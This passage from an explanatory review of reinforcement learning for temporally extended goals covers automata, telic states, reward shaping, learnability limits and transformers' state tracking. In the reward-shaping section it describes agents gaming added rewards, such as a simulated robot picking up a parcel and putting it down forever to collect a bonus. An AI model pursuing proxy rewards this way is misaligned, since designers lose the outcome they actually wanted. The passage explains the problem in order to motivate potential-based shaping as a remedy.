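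The method, TCIRL, relies on what the paper calls markers, which are events that can happen only before the switch or only after it. For example, the switch hasn't happened yet if the symptoms get worse, but it has if they improve without medicine. A single marker therefore determines how the automaton should classify the history up to that point.

The agent starts with a one-state automaton in which the switch never happens, and runs Q-learning on the combined states. After each episode, it checks whether any marker contradicts the automaton. If one does, a program searches for the smallest automaton consistent with all the contradicting episodes so far. The agent then copies its learned values from the old memory states to the new ones that most resemble them, so it doesn't have to start learning from scratch.

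The paper proves that the automaton eventually becomes correct for every history that can occur before an episode ends, and that the policy becomes optimal, provided the markers are suitable and episodes are long enough to reveal any mistake. The episode length needed is at most the number of environment states times the square of the number of memory states. That is about 62,500 steps for the gene task, although 100 were enough in practice.

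In the second test, the agent controls the traffic lights at three junctions. Repeating a certain rhythm of light changes three times in a row permanently attracts more traffic, so here the agent has to avoid the switch. The table shows average returns over 50 training runs of 500,000 steps each. The return can't exceed 100.

| Agent | Gene therapy | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| TCIRL | 83.6 | 64.2 |
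| Neural network that sees the last four steps | 38.1 | 46.1 |
| Q-learning without memory | 32.0 | 21.2 |
| Neural network that sees only the current step | 10.6 | 29.3 |

In both tasks, TCIRL finished within about 0.1 points of an agent that had the correct automaton from the start. In all 50 gene-therapy runs, it found the correct five-state automaton, after an average of 2.2 revisions. In the traffic task, some of its automata were wrong about sequences with two particular actions in a row. Those actions end the episode, so the agent could never see evidence of the mistake and never needed to correct it.

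These results are much better than Gaon and Brafman's, but the agent had more help. A designer had to know which changes in the symptoms would reveal the switch. The agent also received named events, such as "visited site 1", so it didn't have to work out that visits to sites were worth recording.

### Agents that see only images

An agent with a camera receives images, not named events. *DeepDFA* covers a case where the agent knows the automaton for its task but not what the words in it refer to. For example, it knows that it must collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to the door, but not what a pickaxe looks like.

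DeepDFA trains an image classifier without telling it what any image shows. The classifier gives each image a probability for each possible event, and the automaton turns these into probabilities for its own states. If pⱼ is the probability of event j, Tⱼ is a table of the automaton's transitions for that event, and q is the list of state probabilities, then

new q = Σ pⱼ (q × Tⱼ)

Suppose the coffee robot's classifier gives the first image a 70% chance of being the desk and the second a 90% chance of being the coffee cell. The predicted probability of a reward is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the robot receives the reward, training raises this prediction by increasing both of the classifier's probabilities. Over many episodes, the classifier learns from the rewards what the events look like. The agent chooses its actions based on the current image and the state probabilities.

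When rewarded for each bit of progress in a Minecraft-like grid, an agent using DeepDFA earned almost as much as an agent with a reward machine and correct labels. When the reward came only at the end, both did much worse, and the agent with correct labels rarely completed the task by chance.

Rare rewards also make it harder to learn the labels. If the agent must visit a pickaxe, a lava cell and a door in any order, a reward at the end shows that the last image was one of the three, but not which one. Even rewards for progress don't identify it, because a classifier that always swapped "pickaxe" and "door" would still predict every reward correctly. The swap does no harm in this task, but the agent would fail if it then had to visit the pickaxe first.

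Training on many tasks can solve this problem, because a swap that fits one task will contradict another. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, trained one classifier and one policy on 10,000 temporal formulas. They moved the objects in every episode so that the agent couldn't memorise their locations. The agent received 1 when it satisfied a formula, −1 when it made success impossible, and 0 otherwise.

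They compared this agent with one that had correct labels and with a 2020 method by Yen-Ling Kuo, Boris Katz and Andrei Barbu, which builds a network from a module for each word and operator in the formula. The table shows average returns. The longer and additional sequences were new to the agents.

| Tasks | Learned labels | 2020 method | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: several sequences in parallel | 1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
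| Grid: longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Grid: sequences with something to avoid | 0.990 | 0.031 | 0.992 |
| Grid: longer sequences with something to avoid | 0.767 | −0.016 | 0.745 |
| Open plane: several sequences in parallel | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| Open plane: more sequences in parallel | 0.930 | 0.138 | 0.983 |
| Open plane: sequences with something to avoid | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |

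On the grid, the classifier learned the labels within the first 5% of training, and the agent did about as well as the one given correct labels. In the last row, every agent failed because it didn't learn how to act, even though the classifier was more than 95% accurate.

These agents learned what "door" looks like, but they still received a formula for each task, which specified that doors mattered and in what order to visit things.

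### Memory without named states

A recurrent neural network needs neither a formula nor a list of events. It carries a list of numbers, m, from one step to the next and updates it from the latest observation o:

new m = f(m, o)

An automaton works the same way, except that its memory can take only a fixed set of values and someone can say what each one means. DeepDFA's automaton is a recurrent network whose weights a designer sets in advance. An ordinary recurrent network has to learn f from data, and there may be no single number in m that corresponds to "coffee requested".

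The recurrent networks in DeepDFA's experiments earned less reward than its own agents in most settings, often because they settled early on a poor policy. However, the networks received only observations and rewards, while DeepDFA's agents also received the automaton. The comparison measures how much that extra knowledge helps, so it doesn't show that automata are a better kind of memory.

The networks also had enough room to store what they needed, but they had difficulty learning which differences between sequences to store. In one test, they trained on sequences of up to five handwritten zeros and ones, then judged whether sequences of 10 and 15 digits satisfied simple temporal rules. DeepDFA was more accurate than the recurrent networks and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Recurrent networks with 24 hidden units did better than those with 64. Even if each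 unit stored only one bit, 24 units could distinguish more than 16 million cases, far more than such rules require.

The advantage of a supplied automaton was less certain with real video. The task was to tell from surveillance footage whether two people were meeting, walking together or doing neither. DeepDFA's best average score was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for a transformer and 0.56 for a recurrent network, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed events and false alarms. But the test used only three videos, and scores varied widely between runs, so the gap between DeepDFA and the transformer could easily be due to chance.

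Giving a network the last few observations is simpler than training a recurrent network, but it works only if the relevant events are close together. The network in the gene task received the last four steps, but the visits it had to remember could be much further apart. It triggered the switch in 66% of its final test episodes. Its performance was also unstable. Late in training, 39 of its 50 runs dropped at least once from triggering the switch in almost every episode to triggering it in at most a fifth of them.

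### Goals as preferences over experience

These methods all treat the goal and the state as separate, then look for a state that suits the goal. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, propose starting from the goal alone. They define an experience as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a preference over probability distributions of experiences. Two distributions belong to the same "telic state" (from the Greek *telos*, meaning purpose) if they are equally good under the goal.

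*Goals and the Structure of Experience* illustrates this with a walk to the park. Six routes lead there, and some pass your favourite café. If you only want to reach the park, all six are equally good and form one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, they form two, one for the routes that pass the café and one for the rest. The idea comes partly from the 7th-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who argued that we call different objects "cups" because they serve the same purpose, such as drinking.

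A telic state describes all the walks that a policy might produce, not your progress on one of them, so it is not a memory state. Halfway to the park, your next move depends on whether you have already bought coffee, which the telic state doesn't record. Two policies that lead past the café on 60% of walks could share a telic state even if they do so on different days. In this theory, the policy may depend on the whole history, so the agent still needs some way to remember whether it has bought coffee.

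Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, add a limit on how much an agent can change its policy at once. They measure the change from a distribution of experiences Q to a new one P by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) log₂ [P(h) / Q(h)]

where the sum runs over experiences h. A set of telic states is "telic-controllable" if the agent can reach every one of them from its usual policy in a finite number of changes, each within the limit.

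For example, suppose you pass the café on half of your walks and want to pass it on all of them. If nothing else about the walks changes, this is a change of 1 bit. An agent limited to 0.6 bits per step can't make the change in one step, but it can first increase the share to 90%, which takes 0.53 bits, and then to 100%, which takes another 0.15. When an agent can't reach a telic state within its limit, Amir and colleagues' algorithm adds an intermediate one, so that a partial change counts as progress.

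The paper illustrates the algorithm with a simulated agent that takes 30 random steps along a line, starting at 0. Its goal is to finish between 1 and 3 and not between −3 and −1. To count as reaching the desired telic state, its policy must make the first outcome at least 10 percentage points more likely than the second. Its usual steps average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and it can change its policy by at most 1 bit per step. According to the paper, moving the target half a unit to the right puts the desired telic state out of reach, and adding an intermediate state makes it reachable again.

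The stated numbers don't support this. Steps with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 differ from the usual ones by only 0.47 bits. They take the agent to the moved target 28% of the time and to the region it wants to avoid 6% of the time, so the agent can reach the desired telic state without help. The example explains how the algorithm works but isn't evidence that it is useful.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* also makes a testable prediction about its task of visiting locations in order within time limits. Agents with telic states should learn such tasks faster than agents that learn only from rewards, because they could group together all the experiences that meet the conditions, ignore everything else, and replay the most useful experiences more often.

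The prediction assumes that the agent has "a sufficiently detailed representation of its own goal". For this task, the agent must already be able to tell which sequences and time intervals count as success, which Gaon and Brafman's agents had to discover. An agent with a reward machine has the same knowledge, so a fair test would compare it with the agent in the prediction. The agent also has little useful experience to replay until it has completed at least part of the sequence.

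### Evidence from animals and people

Amir, Niv and Langdon applied their theory to rats choosing between two wells of sugar water. On some trials, a smell signalled which well to use, and on others the rat could choose. One well gave a larger amount or a shorter wait, and the better side changed during the session. The researchers modelled each rat's goal as a weighted sum of three differences: large minus small rewards, short minus long waits, and right minus left choices. They found the weights that best fitted each rat's behaviour. Compared with simulated rats that chose at random, real rats had higher weights for large rewards and short waits, but not for either side.

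This fits common sense but is little evidence of how rats represent the task, because the model's best weights are always proportional to the differences. If a rat's average differences per trial were 0.3 for amount, 0.4 for waiting and 0 for side, its weights would be 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The weights therefore only describe what the rat obtained. They also don't depend on the order of events, so the experiment doesn't test memory for a sequence.

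Brain recordings provide more direct evidence. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* cites studies in which place cells, neurons that respond to particular locations, represented goal locations more strongly than other locations. It also cites studies in which grid cells, once thought to provide a fixed coordinate system, adapted to an animal's current goals, and others in which activity in the prefrontal cortex of animals and people changed with the task. One recent study found that the brain's memory system organised actions by how similar their outcomes were in the ways that mattered for the goal.

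These findings support the view that goals influence how brains represent a situation. They don't show that brains store telic states, since a brain could instead keep a general map and mark the valuable places on it. The theory makes the stricter prediction that the brain should represent the motivational side of two experiences differently only if it prefers one of them.

### What competence at long goals implies

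The discussion so far has covered what an agent must learn about its goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study what an agent must have learned about its environment if it can achieve many different goals.

Goals can be built from simple parts. Each part requires the agent to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action in one of them, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n parts has depth n. A composite goal offers a choice between sequences, and its depth is that of the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

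An agent counts as competent at depth n if, for every composite goal up to that depth, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves 80% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate of P with an error of at most

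√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a move that works 80% of the time, the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth | Maximum error with δ = 0.1 | Maximum error with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent that does even a tenth as well as possible on very deep goals must have learned the environment accurately.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the robot has to try a slippery move ten times. If its first action is a, it must get at most k successes, and if it is b, it must get more than k. An optimal robot chooses the bet it is more likely to win. With a success rate of 80%, there is a 68% chance of more than seven successes and a 38% chance of more than eight. The robot therefore switches from b to a when k reaches 8, which gives an estimate of 8/10 for the success rate. Each try adds two parts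 to the goal, one for making the move and one for its result, so deeper goals allow more tries and a better estimate.

Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can derive any useful bounds on these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step. To choose the best single move, the agent needs to know which move is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

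The theorem applies to any agent that meets the standard, however it was trained, including Q-learning agents that never build an explicit model. Their policies must still contain the information, though they don't necessarily use it to plan. The estimate depends only on the agent's first action for each goal, so it shows what the agent knows about the environment but not how it keeps track of its progress.

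The agent may also know little about rare events. If a move fails once in a thousand tries, an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 100 could be wrong about the failure rate by 0.0047, which is almost five times the rate.

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full environment state and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For agents that may choose at random, the result requires δ to be below 1/2. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two bets would always do at least half as well as possible, so it could meet a standard of δ = 1/2 without revealing anything about the probabilities. Cifuentes also shows that the agent only has to be competent at a smaller set of the composite goals of depth n. The size of this set grows exponentially with n,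 while the total number of such goals grows doubly exponentially.

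## Why can a distant goal be hard to learn even with the right states?

A robot that has to do ten subtasks in a fixed order needs only 11 memory states, but it may never learn the task if the only reward comes at the end. Suppose the robot moves at random and completes each subtask one time in ten. It would complete six in a row once in a million attempts, and all ten once in ten billion. If its Q-learning table starts at 0, every entry stays at 0 until the first success, so the robot learns nothing from the failed attempts.

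In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better than trying action sequences one by one. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) considers tasks in which only one sequence of actions earns a reward and the others give no hint of which one it is. It proves that with A actions and T steps, any algorithm needs at least T(Aᵀ/2 − 1) steps of experience on some task of this kind. For four actions and ten steps, that is about 5.2 million steps, although 12 memory states are enough to judge the task, one for each number of correct moves so far from 0 to 10 and one for a mistake.

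Experiments also show that tasks needing few states can be hard to learn. In *T4NMTD*, Miao, Lu and colleagues compared their method with six earlier ones on eight tasks whose automata have 5 to 26 states. Of the 48 pairings of an earlier method with a task, 32 ended with a success rate of 0% and only 9 with 100%. In one task, a racing car had to reach four targets in order, which takes five automaton states. The best earlier method succeeded 40% of the time, while their method succeeded every time after about 1.1 million steps.

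T4NMTD trains a separate learner for each kind of subtask. When one learner finishes its part, the program saves the situation, and another learner can start from there. The car can then practise reaching the fourth target without first reaching the other three by chance. If each of six subtasks succeeds one time in ten, an agent that practises them separately needs about 60 attempts to succeed once at each. However, the program has to return to saved situations, which is possible in some simulators but not for a robot in a real office.

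### What discounting does to a distant reward

Even after the robot has found the reward, discounting can make it almost worthless. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away has a present value of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Small errors in the robot's estimates can easily hide a difference of that size.

Raising γ makes the distant reward count for more, but the agent may also need more experience. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the standard worst case, in which the number of samples needed for a fixed permitted error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)³.

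| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Present value of 1 in 1,000 steps | Worst-case samples, compared with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.00004 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.37 | 1,000 times |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 0.90 | 1,000,000 times |

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains most of this growth. Suppose an agent keeps facing the same choice between two actions, one of which is slightly better. If the wrong choice loses ε of reward each time, the total loss is about ε/(1 − γ). To keep the total below ε, the agent has to detect a difference as small as ε(1 − γ). Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so this takes about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) samples. In the example from *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012), the agent also waits about 1/(1 − γ) steps between choices. Every step on which it still plans to choose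 wrongly counts as a mistake, which adds a third factor of 1/(1 − γ).

That worst case allows rewards at every step, so a task with a single reward at the end may need less experience.

Discounting can also change which policy is best. Suppose the robot can take a short route that takes 10 steps and succeeds half the time, or a safe one that takes 100 steps and always succeeds. With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.45 and the safe one 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, so the robot chooses the short route. With γ = 0.999, the values are 0.50 and 0.90, so it chooses the safe one. No single value of γ works in every building. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof that no translation of "reach the target" into discounted rewards always preserves the best policies, even approximately.

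Another response is to shorten the horizon over which the agent learns. Q-learning passes information back one step at a time, so an estimate 1,000 steps from the reward depends on a chain of 1,000 other estimates. If each update covers 50 steps, the chain has 20 links. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested this on agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. On long, complex tasks, standard methods often levelled off far below the best possible performance, even with around a billion recorded steps. Methods with shorter horizons kept improving with more data.

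*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can lose information that the agent can't recover. For example, if the agent learns from separate 50-step segments and a coffee request comes 60 steps before the delivery, no segment contains both. A memory state for open requests would solve this particular problem.

### Paying for progress without changing the goal

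Adding rewards for progress, which researchers call reward shaping, can help when the reward for reaching the goal is rare, but the agent can end up pursuing the extra rewards instead of the goal. Slides from a course at Brown University (2024) give the example of an agent that has to ride a bicycle to a distant place and gets an extra reward for staying balanced. If turning towards the destination risks a fall, the policy that earns the most reward may be to ride in circles.

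The same thing can happen when an agent can undo a step. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel 20 steps away, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for picking it up. With γ = 0.99, picking up the parcel and delivering it is worth 1 + 10 × 0.99²⁰ = 9.2. Picking it up and putting it down forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²) = 50, so the robot never delivers the parcel.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for each move from s to s′:

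F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is 1 when the robot holds the parcel and 0 otherwise, picking up the parcel earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Putting it down one step later earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is worth −0.99 when discounted back to the time of the pickup. The two amounts cancel, so the robot gains nothing by picking the parcel up and putting it down again.

The same cancellation happens on every route. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

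[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave only a term that depends on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, except one that only rescales the original reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

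Shaping doesn't change the best policy, but it helps the agent learn by giving it feedback sooner. In the ideal case, Φ(s) is the highest expected return from s. The best action in each state then has a total shaped value of 0 and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent can identify a good action by looking one step ahead.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in episodes that end, the potential of every final state must be zero. Otherwise, a robot could earn extra reward for still holding the parcel when time runs out.

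### Using the automaton to measure progress

For a temporally extended goal, the potential can depend on the memory state. *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a robot that must make sure a patient takes medication after lunch. The automaton's three states have potentials of 0 before lunch, 50 after lunch and 100 once the patient has taken the medication. In general, the potential rises as fewer automaton transitions remain before success. At the end of an episode, the method subtracts any remaining potential.

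Camacho and colleagues tested this on planners, which are given the transition probabilities but search only a limited number of steps ahead. In one problem, a student had to pass every course in a degree, taking prerequisites first. For degrees with 12 or 16 courses, each of the five planners succeeded in at most 2 of 30 runs without shaping and in at least 29 with it. Without shaping, the simplest planner failed every run on all four degrees.

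Shaping also helps agents that have to learn the environment. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), an agent with shaping learned a sequence of three subtasks within 75 training episodes. Without shaping, its average success probability over 75 episodes was 5.67%, and it needed many more episodes to reach a similar level.

However, a potential based only on the automaton is the same everywhere until the agent completes the current subtask. A robot beside the coffee machine has the same potential as one at the other end of the building. *PlatoLTL* (2026) points out this limitation and reports a task with a robot arm and cubes in which this kind of shaping gave no improvement at all. *AtomicRL* (2026) deals with it by adding an estimate of progress within the current subtask. With K subtasks, of which the agent is on number z, and B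 levels of progress numbered from 0, the potential is

Φ = (z − 1 + c/B) / K

where c is the current level. An agent at level 2 of 4 on the third of five subtasks has a potential of (2 + 0.5)/5 = 0.5.

The guarantee about the best policy also doesn't ensure that an algorithm will find that policy. When *RECREG* (2026) used distance through the automaton as the potential, one algorithm became less stable and settled on a worse policy. Another, a form of Q-learning, collapsed to the safest policy, which earned no reward. A different potential improved both algorithms.

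Some researchers deliberately give up the guarantee. If potentials cancel over a whole episode, a failed attempt that completes nine steps out of ten gets the same total as one that completes none, so an algorithm that compares only total scores cannot learn from the difference. *Tev* (2026), which trains software agents on long tasks, lets partial progress raise the total but ensures that every successful attempt still scores higher than every failed one.

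### Treating a failure as a success at something else

Hindsight experience replay, a method from 2017, gets feedback from failed attempts without using a potential. If a car is supposed to park in one space and ends up in another, the program stores the attempt again as though the space it reached had been the goal. The agent then has an example of success, which a neural network can use to learn about nearby goals.

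Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, applied this to temporally extended goals written in a version of LTLf that allows conditions on numbers, such as "the car is within 0.03 of this point". A general-purpose solver checks these conditions, so nobody has to program a labelling function.

Here a goal is an environment state paired with an automaton state. If a car passes one checkpoint and then stops in the wrong place, the method can relabel the run as a success at the goal of being in that place after passing one checkpoint. The method also copies each run with other automaton states, as counterfactual updates for reward machines do, and relabels the copies. With five automaton states, one real run produces ten artificial ones.

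The researchers compared four versions of the same learning algorithm: with neither technique, with each alone, and with both. They ran each version 20 times on four parking tasks. In the hardest, the car had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park in a particular space, facing the right way. Only the combination learned this task. Counterfactual updates alone helped with more complex automata but did little when the final parking position was hard to find. On three tasks with a robot arm, the combination usually did at least as well as the best alternative, but no version had a clearly higher success rate. The study didn't include reward shaping, so it doesn't show whether shaping works better than these techniques.

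### Recording progress in more detail

An automaton discards everything that doesn't affect success, but some of that detail could help an agent explore. Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, propose keeping it. Their algorithm labels each part of a temporal formula true, false or open (still undecided) at every step so far.

An agent might have to collect keys A and B in either order. At first, "eventually key A", "eventually key B" and the whole goal are all open. When the agent collects key A, the first becomes true and the other two stay open. The algorithm keeps labels for earlier steps, so the final record shows which key came first. An automaton for the goal no longer records the order once the agent has both keys.

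The formula for the rule "whenever α happens, β must happen at the next step" has five parts, which allow up to 3⁵ = 243 combinations of labels at each step. The automaton in the paper has four states. The computation needed for tracking is at most proportional to 2ᴸn², where L is the height of the formula's tree of parts and n is the number of steps.

Brindise and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when its record differs from those of behaviours it has already learned, so that it looks for new ways to do the task. They haven't yet tested this in a learning experiment. They also suggest using the full record as the state of a reward machine, which could make the number of states explode again. Five parts over ten steps give 50 labels, with up to 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, combinations, though many of these can't occur.

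### Why no amount of experience may be enough

For some goals, no exploration strategy can guarantee that the agent learns a good policy. A common standard for such guarantees is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The designer chooses a permitted error and a permitted probability of failure. The algorithm must then find a policy within that error of the best one, failing with no more than the permitted probability, after a number of steps that it can set without knowing the transition probabilities.

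In 2022, Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved that a goal in linear temporal logic can meet this standard in every environment only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has achieved it. The goal "never enter the room" does not meet this condition, because a robot that has stayed out for a million steps could still enter on the next one.

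Suppose the robot must choose one of two places to stand forever. One is safe. At the other, the floor is slightly slippery, and on each step the robot has a one-in-100-million chance of sliding into the room. Over unlimited time it will almost certainly slide in, so the first place has a success probability of 1 and the second has 0. But if the robot tests the slippery place for a million steps, it has a 99% chance of seeing no slip. It then has no evidence about which place is which and can only guess. Testing for longer doesn't solve the problem, because for any number of steps chosen in advance, there could be a building where slips are so rare that the robot would probably not see one.

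A time limit removes the difficulty. If the robot only has to stay out for 1,000 steps, a one-in-100-million chance of slipping at each step lowers its chance of success by 0.001 percentage points, so either place is good enough. If an error of one percentage point is allowed, the robot only has to detect slips with a probability of at least about 1 in 100,000 per step. Watching each place for 300,000 steps gives it a 95% chance of seeing a slip with that probability.

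Discounted goals avoid this problem for a similar reason. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-learning Objectives Are Pac-learnable*, note that both discounted rewards and rewards over a fixed number of steps are PAC-learnable, and give conditions under which other goals are too. With γ = 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 steps contributes at most about 0.00004 of the maximum return. Discounting makes a guarantee possible by giving the distant future almost no weight, but this can also make a distant reward too small to detect.

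### Guarantees for goals without a time limit

An agent can learn a goal with no time limit if it has some information about the environment. If the robot in the example knows that every possible slip has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, watching each place for 3,000 steps gives it a 95% chance of detecting the slippery one. Palasamudram and colleagues list other kinds of information that make PAC learning possible, including how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behaviour and the expected distance to the target.

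Their own method replaces this information with a series of guesses. At stage k, the algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. It also sets the permitted error and the permitted probability of failure to 1/2ᵏ. The guess first becomes low enough for the slippery floor at stage 27.

From some stage on, the guess is correct and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within that error of the best must be optimal. The permitted failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The algorithm therefore eventually produces only optimal policies. The agent can't tell when this has happened, because that depends on probabilities it doesn't know.

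Palasamudram and colleagues tested a practical version of the algorithm on nine standard problems, with ten trials each. The learned policy's success rate settled after 2.3 stages on average. In the problem they examined most closely, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the best possible success rate began to converge only around stage 16, long after it had found an optimal policy. Such early success depends on the environment. At stage 2, the algorithm assumes that every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1/4, so a robot on the slippery floor would still be guessing.

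## Do agents built on language models avoid the problem?

A language model that has to do 20 errands reads the list and the record of what it has done, then picks the next errand, even if it has never seen that list before. The goal still requires as many memory states as it would for any other agent, but the model works out its next action from text instead of looking it up in a table with about a million rows, one for each combination of finished errands. To do this well, it has to correctly identify at every step which errands are done and which are left.

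### The history as text

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To turn a model into an agent, a developer writes a program that sends the model an instruction, carries out the commands the model writes, and adds the results to the text the model reads. This growing text is the model's context. For the coffee goal, the context might contain the sentence "deliver coffee when somebody has asked for it", followed by a log of every cell the robot has entered.

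A language model's context contains the full history, which Q-learning can't use as its state because it almost never sees the same history twice. A language model uses the same weights for every history, and it has learned from text that "collected the post at 9:10" and "post: done" mean much the same thing on a list of errands. A short rule such as "go to the nearest errand that isn't done" also covers all 1,048,576 memory states.

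Other neural networks share this advantage. Abate and colleagues' agent handled new goals whose automata had hundreds of states. But a program kept track of what that agent had left to do, while a language model usually has to infer this from the log.

### Tracking events with a fixed number of layers

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position collects information from earlier positions. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, so the number of operations it can do in sequence depends on the number of layers, not the length of the log. An automaton that reads 1,000 events makes 1,000 updates in sequence, far more than the number of layers in a typical transformer.

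Many goals have a shortcut. A coffee request is open exactly when the robot's latest visit to either the desk or the coffee cell was to the desk, so the model can tell by looking back through the log once. To check whether the robot has watered the plant an even number of times, the model can count all the visits at once. For errands that can be done in any order, it only has to check whether each one appears in the log.

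A more general shortcut works for every finite automaton. Each event is a rule that gives the new memory state for each old one, and two consecutive rules combine into one. For instance, "desk, then coffee" leaves the coffee bit at 0 whatever it was before. Merging neighbouring events in pairs turns eight rules into four, then two, then one. A log of 1,024 events takes ten rounds, and each doubling of its length adds one more.

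*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shows that such shortcuts are very common and that ordinary training finds them. The paper also describes automata for which the number of layers doesn't have to grow even logarithmically with sequence length. It identifies them using Krohn–Rhodes theory, which breaks an automaton down into simple parts, such as bits that an event can reset and counters that wrap around.

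Some goals seem to have no shortcut that short. Suppose five parcels sit on five shelves, and each event swaps the parcels on two of the shelves. The parcels have 5! = 120 possible arrangements, so 120 memory states are enough to track them. But the result depends on the order of the swaps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only what a very shallow type of circuit can. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits can't track swaps like these. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can track the parcels through arbitrarily long logs without writing anything down.

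The number of memory states a task needs is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a transformer. Tracking twenty errands takes over a million states but has an easy shortcut, while tracking the parcels takes only 120 and probably has none. The limit applies to logs of unlimited length, so a transformer with enough layers to merge events in pairs could, in principle, follow 1,000 swaps.

### Writing down each step

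A model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought. If it writes the new arrangement of the shelves after each swap, each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so each step is easy even for a model with few layers. The written lines serve the same purpose as the list of numbers that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next.

In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that what a transformer can compute depends on how many intermediate steps it writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. A transformer with a small change to the standard design can run any finite automaton if it writes one step per event. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial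 time. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will produce them.

### A test with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how long models can keep track of something when they already know what to do. Each model got a dictionary that assigns common five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. If "apple" is 37 and "river" is −12, the total after both is 25. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge and the words supply the plan, so a model can fail only by carrying out the plan incorrectly.

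The task needs little memory. After n words, the total is between −99n and 99n, so there are at most 198n + 1 memory states. After 100 words, that is 19,801 states, and the model can write any of them in a few digits.

The researchers first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing any reasoning. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake, even though all except the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

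Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when every earlier answer was correct, these models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the cause. The more wrong answers the researchers put in, the further accuracy fell, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct, but they too got worse when the answers contained errors.

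Sinha and colleagues think this happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. They also found signs of the effect in more realistic tests involving household tasks, online shopping and answering questions with tools.

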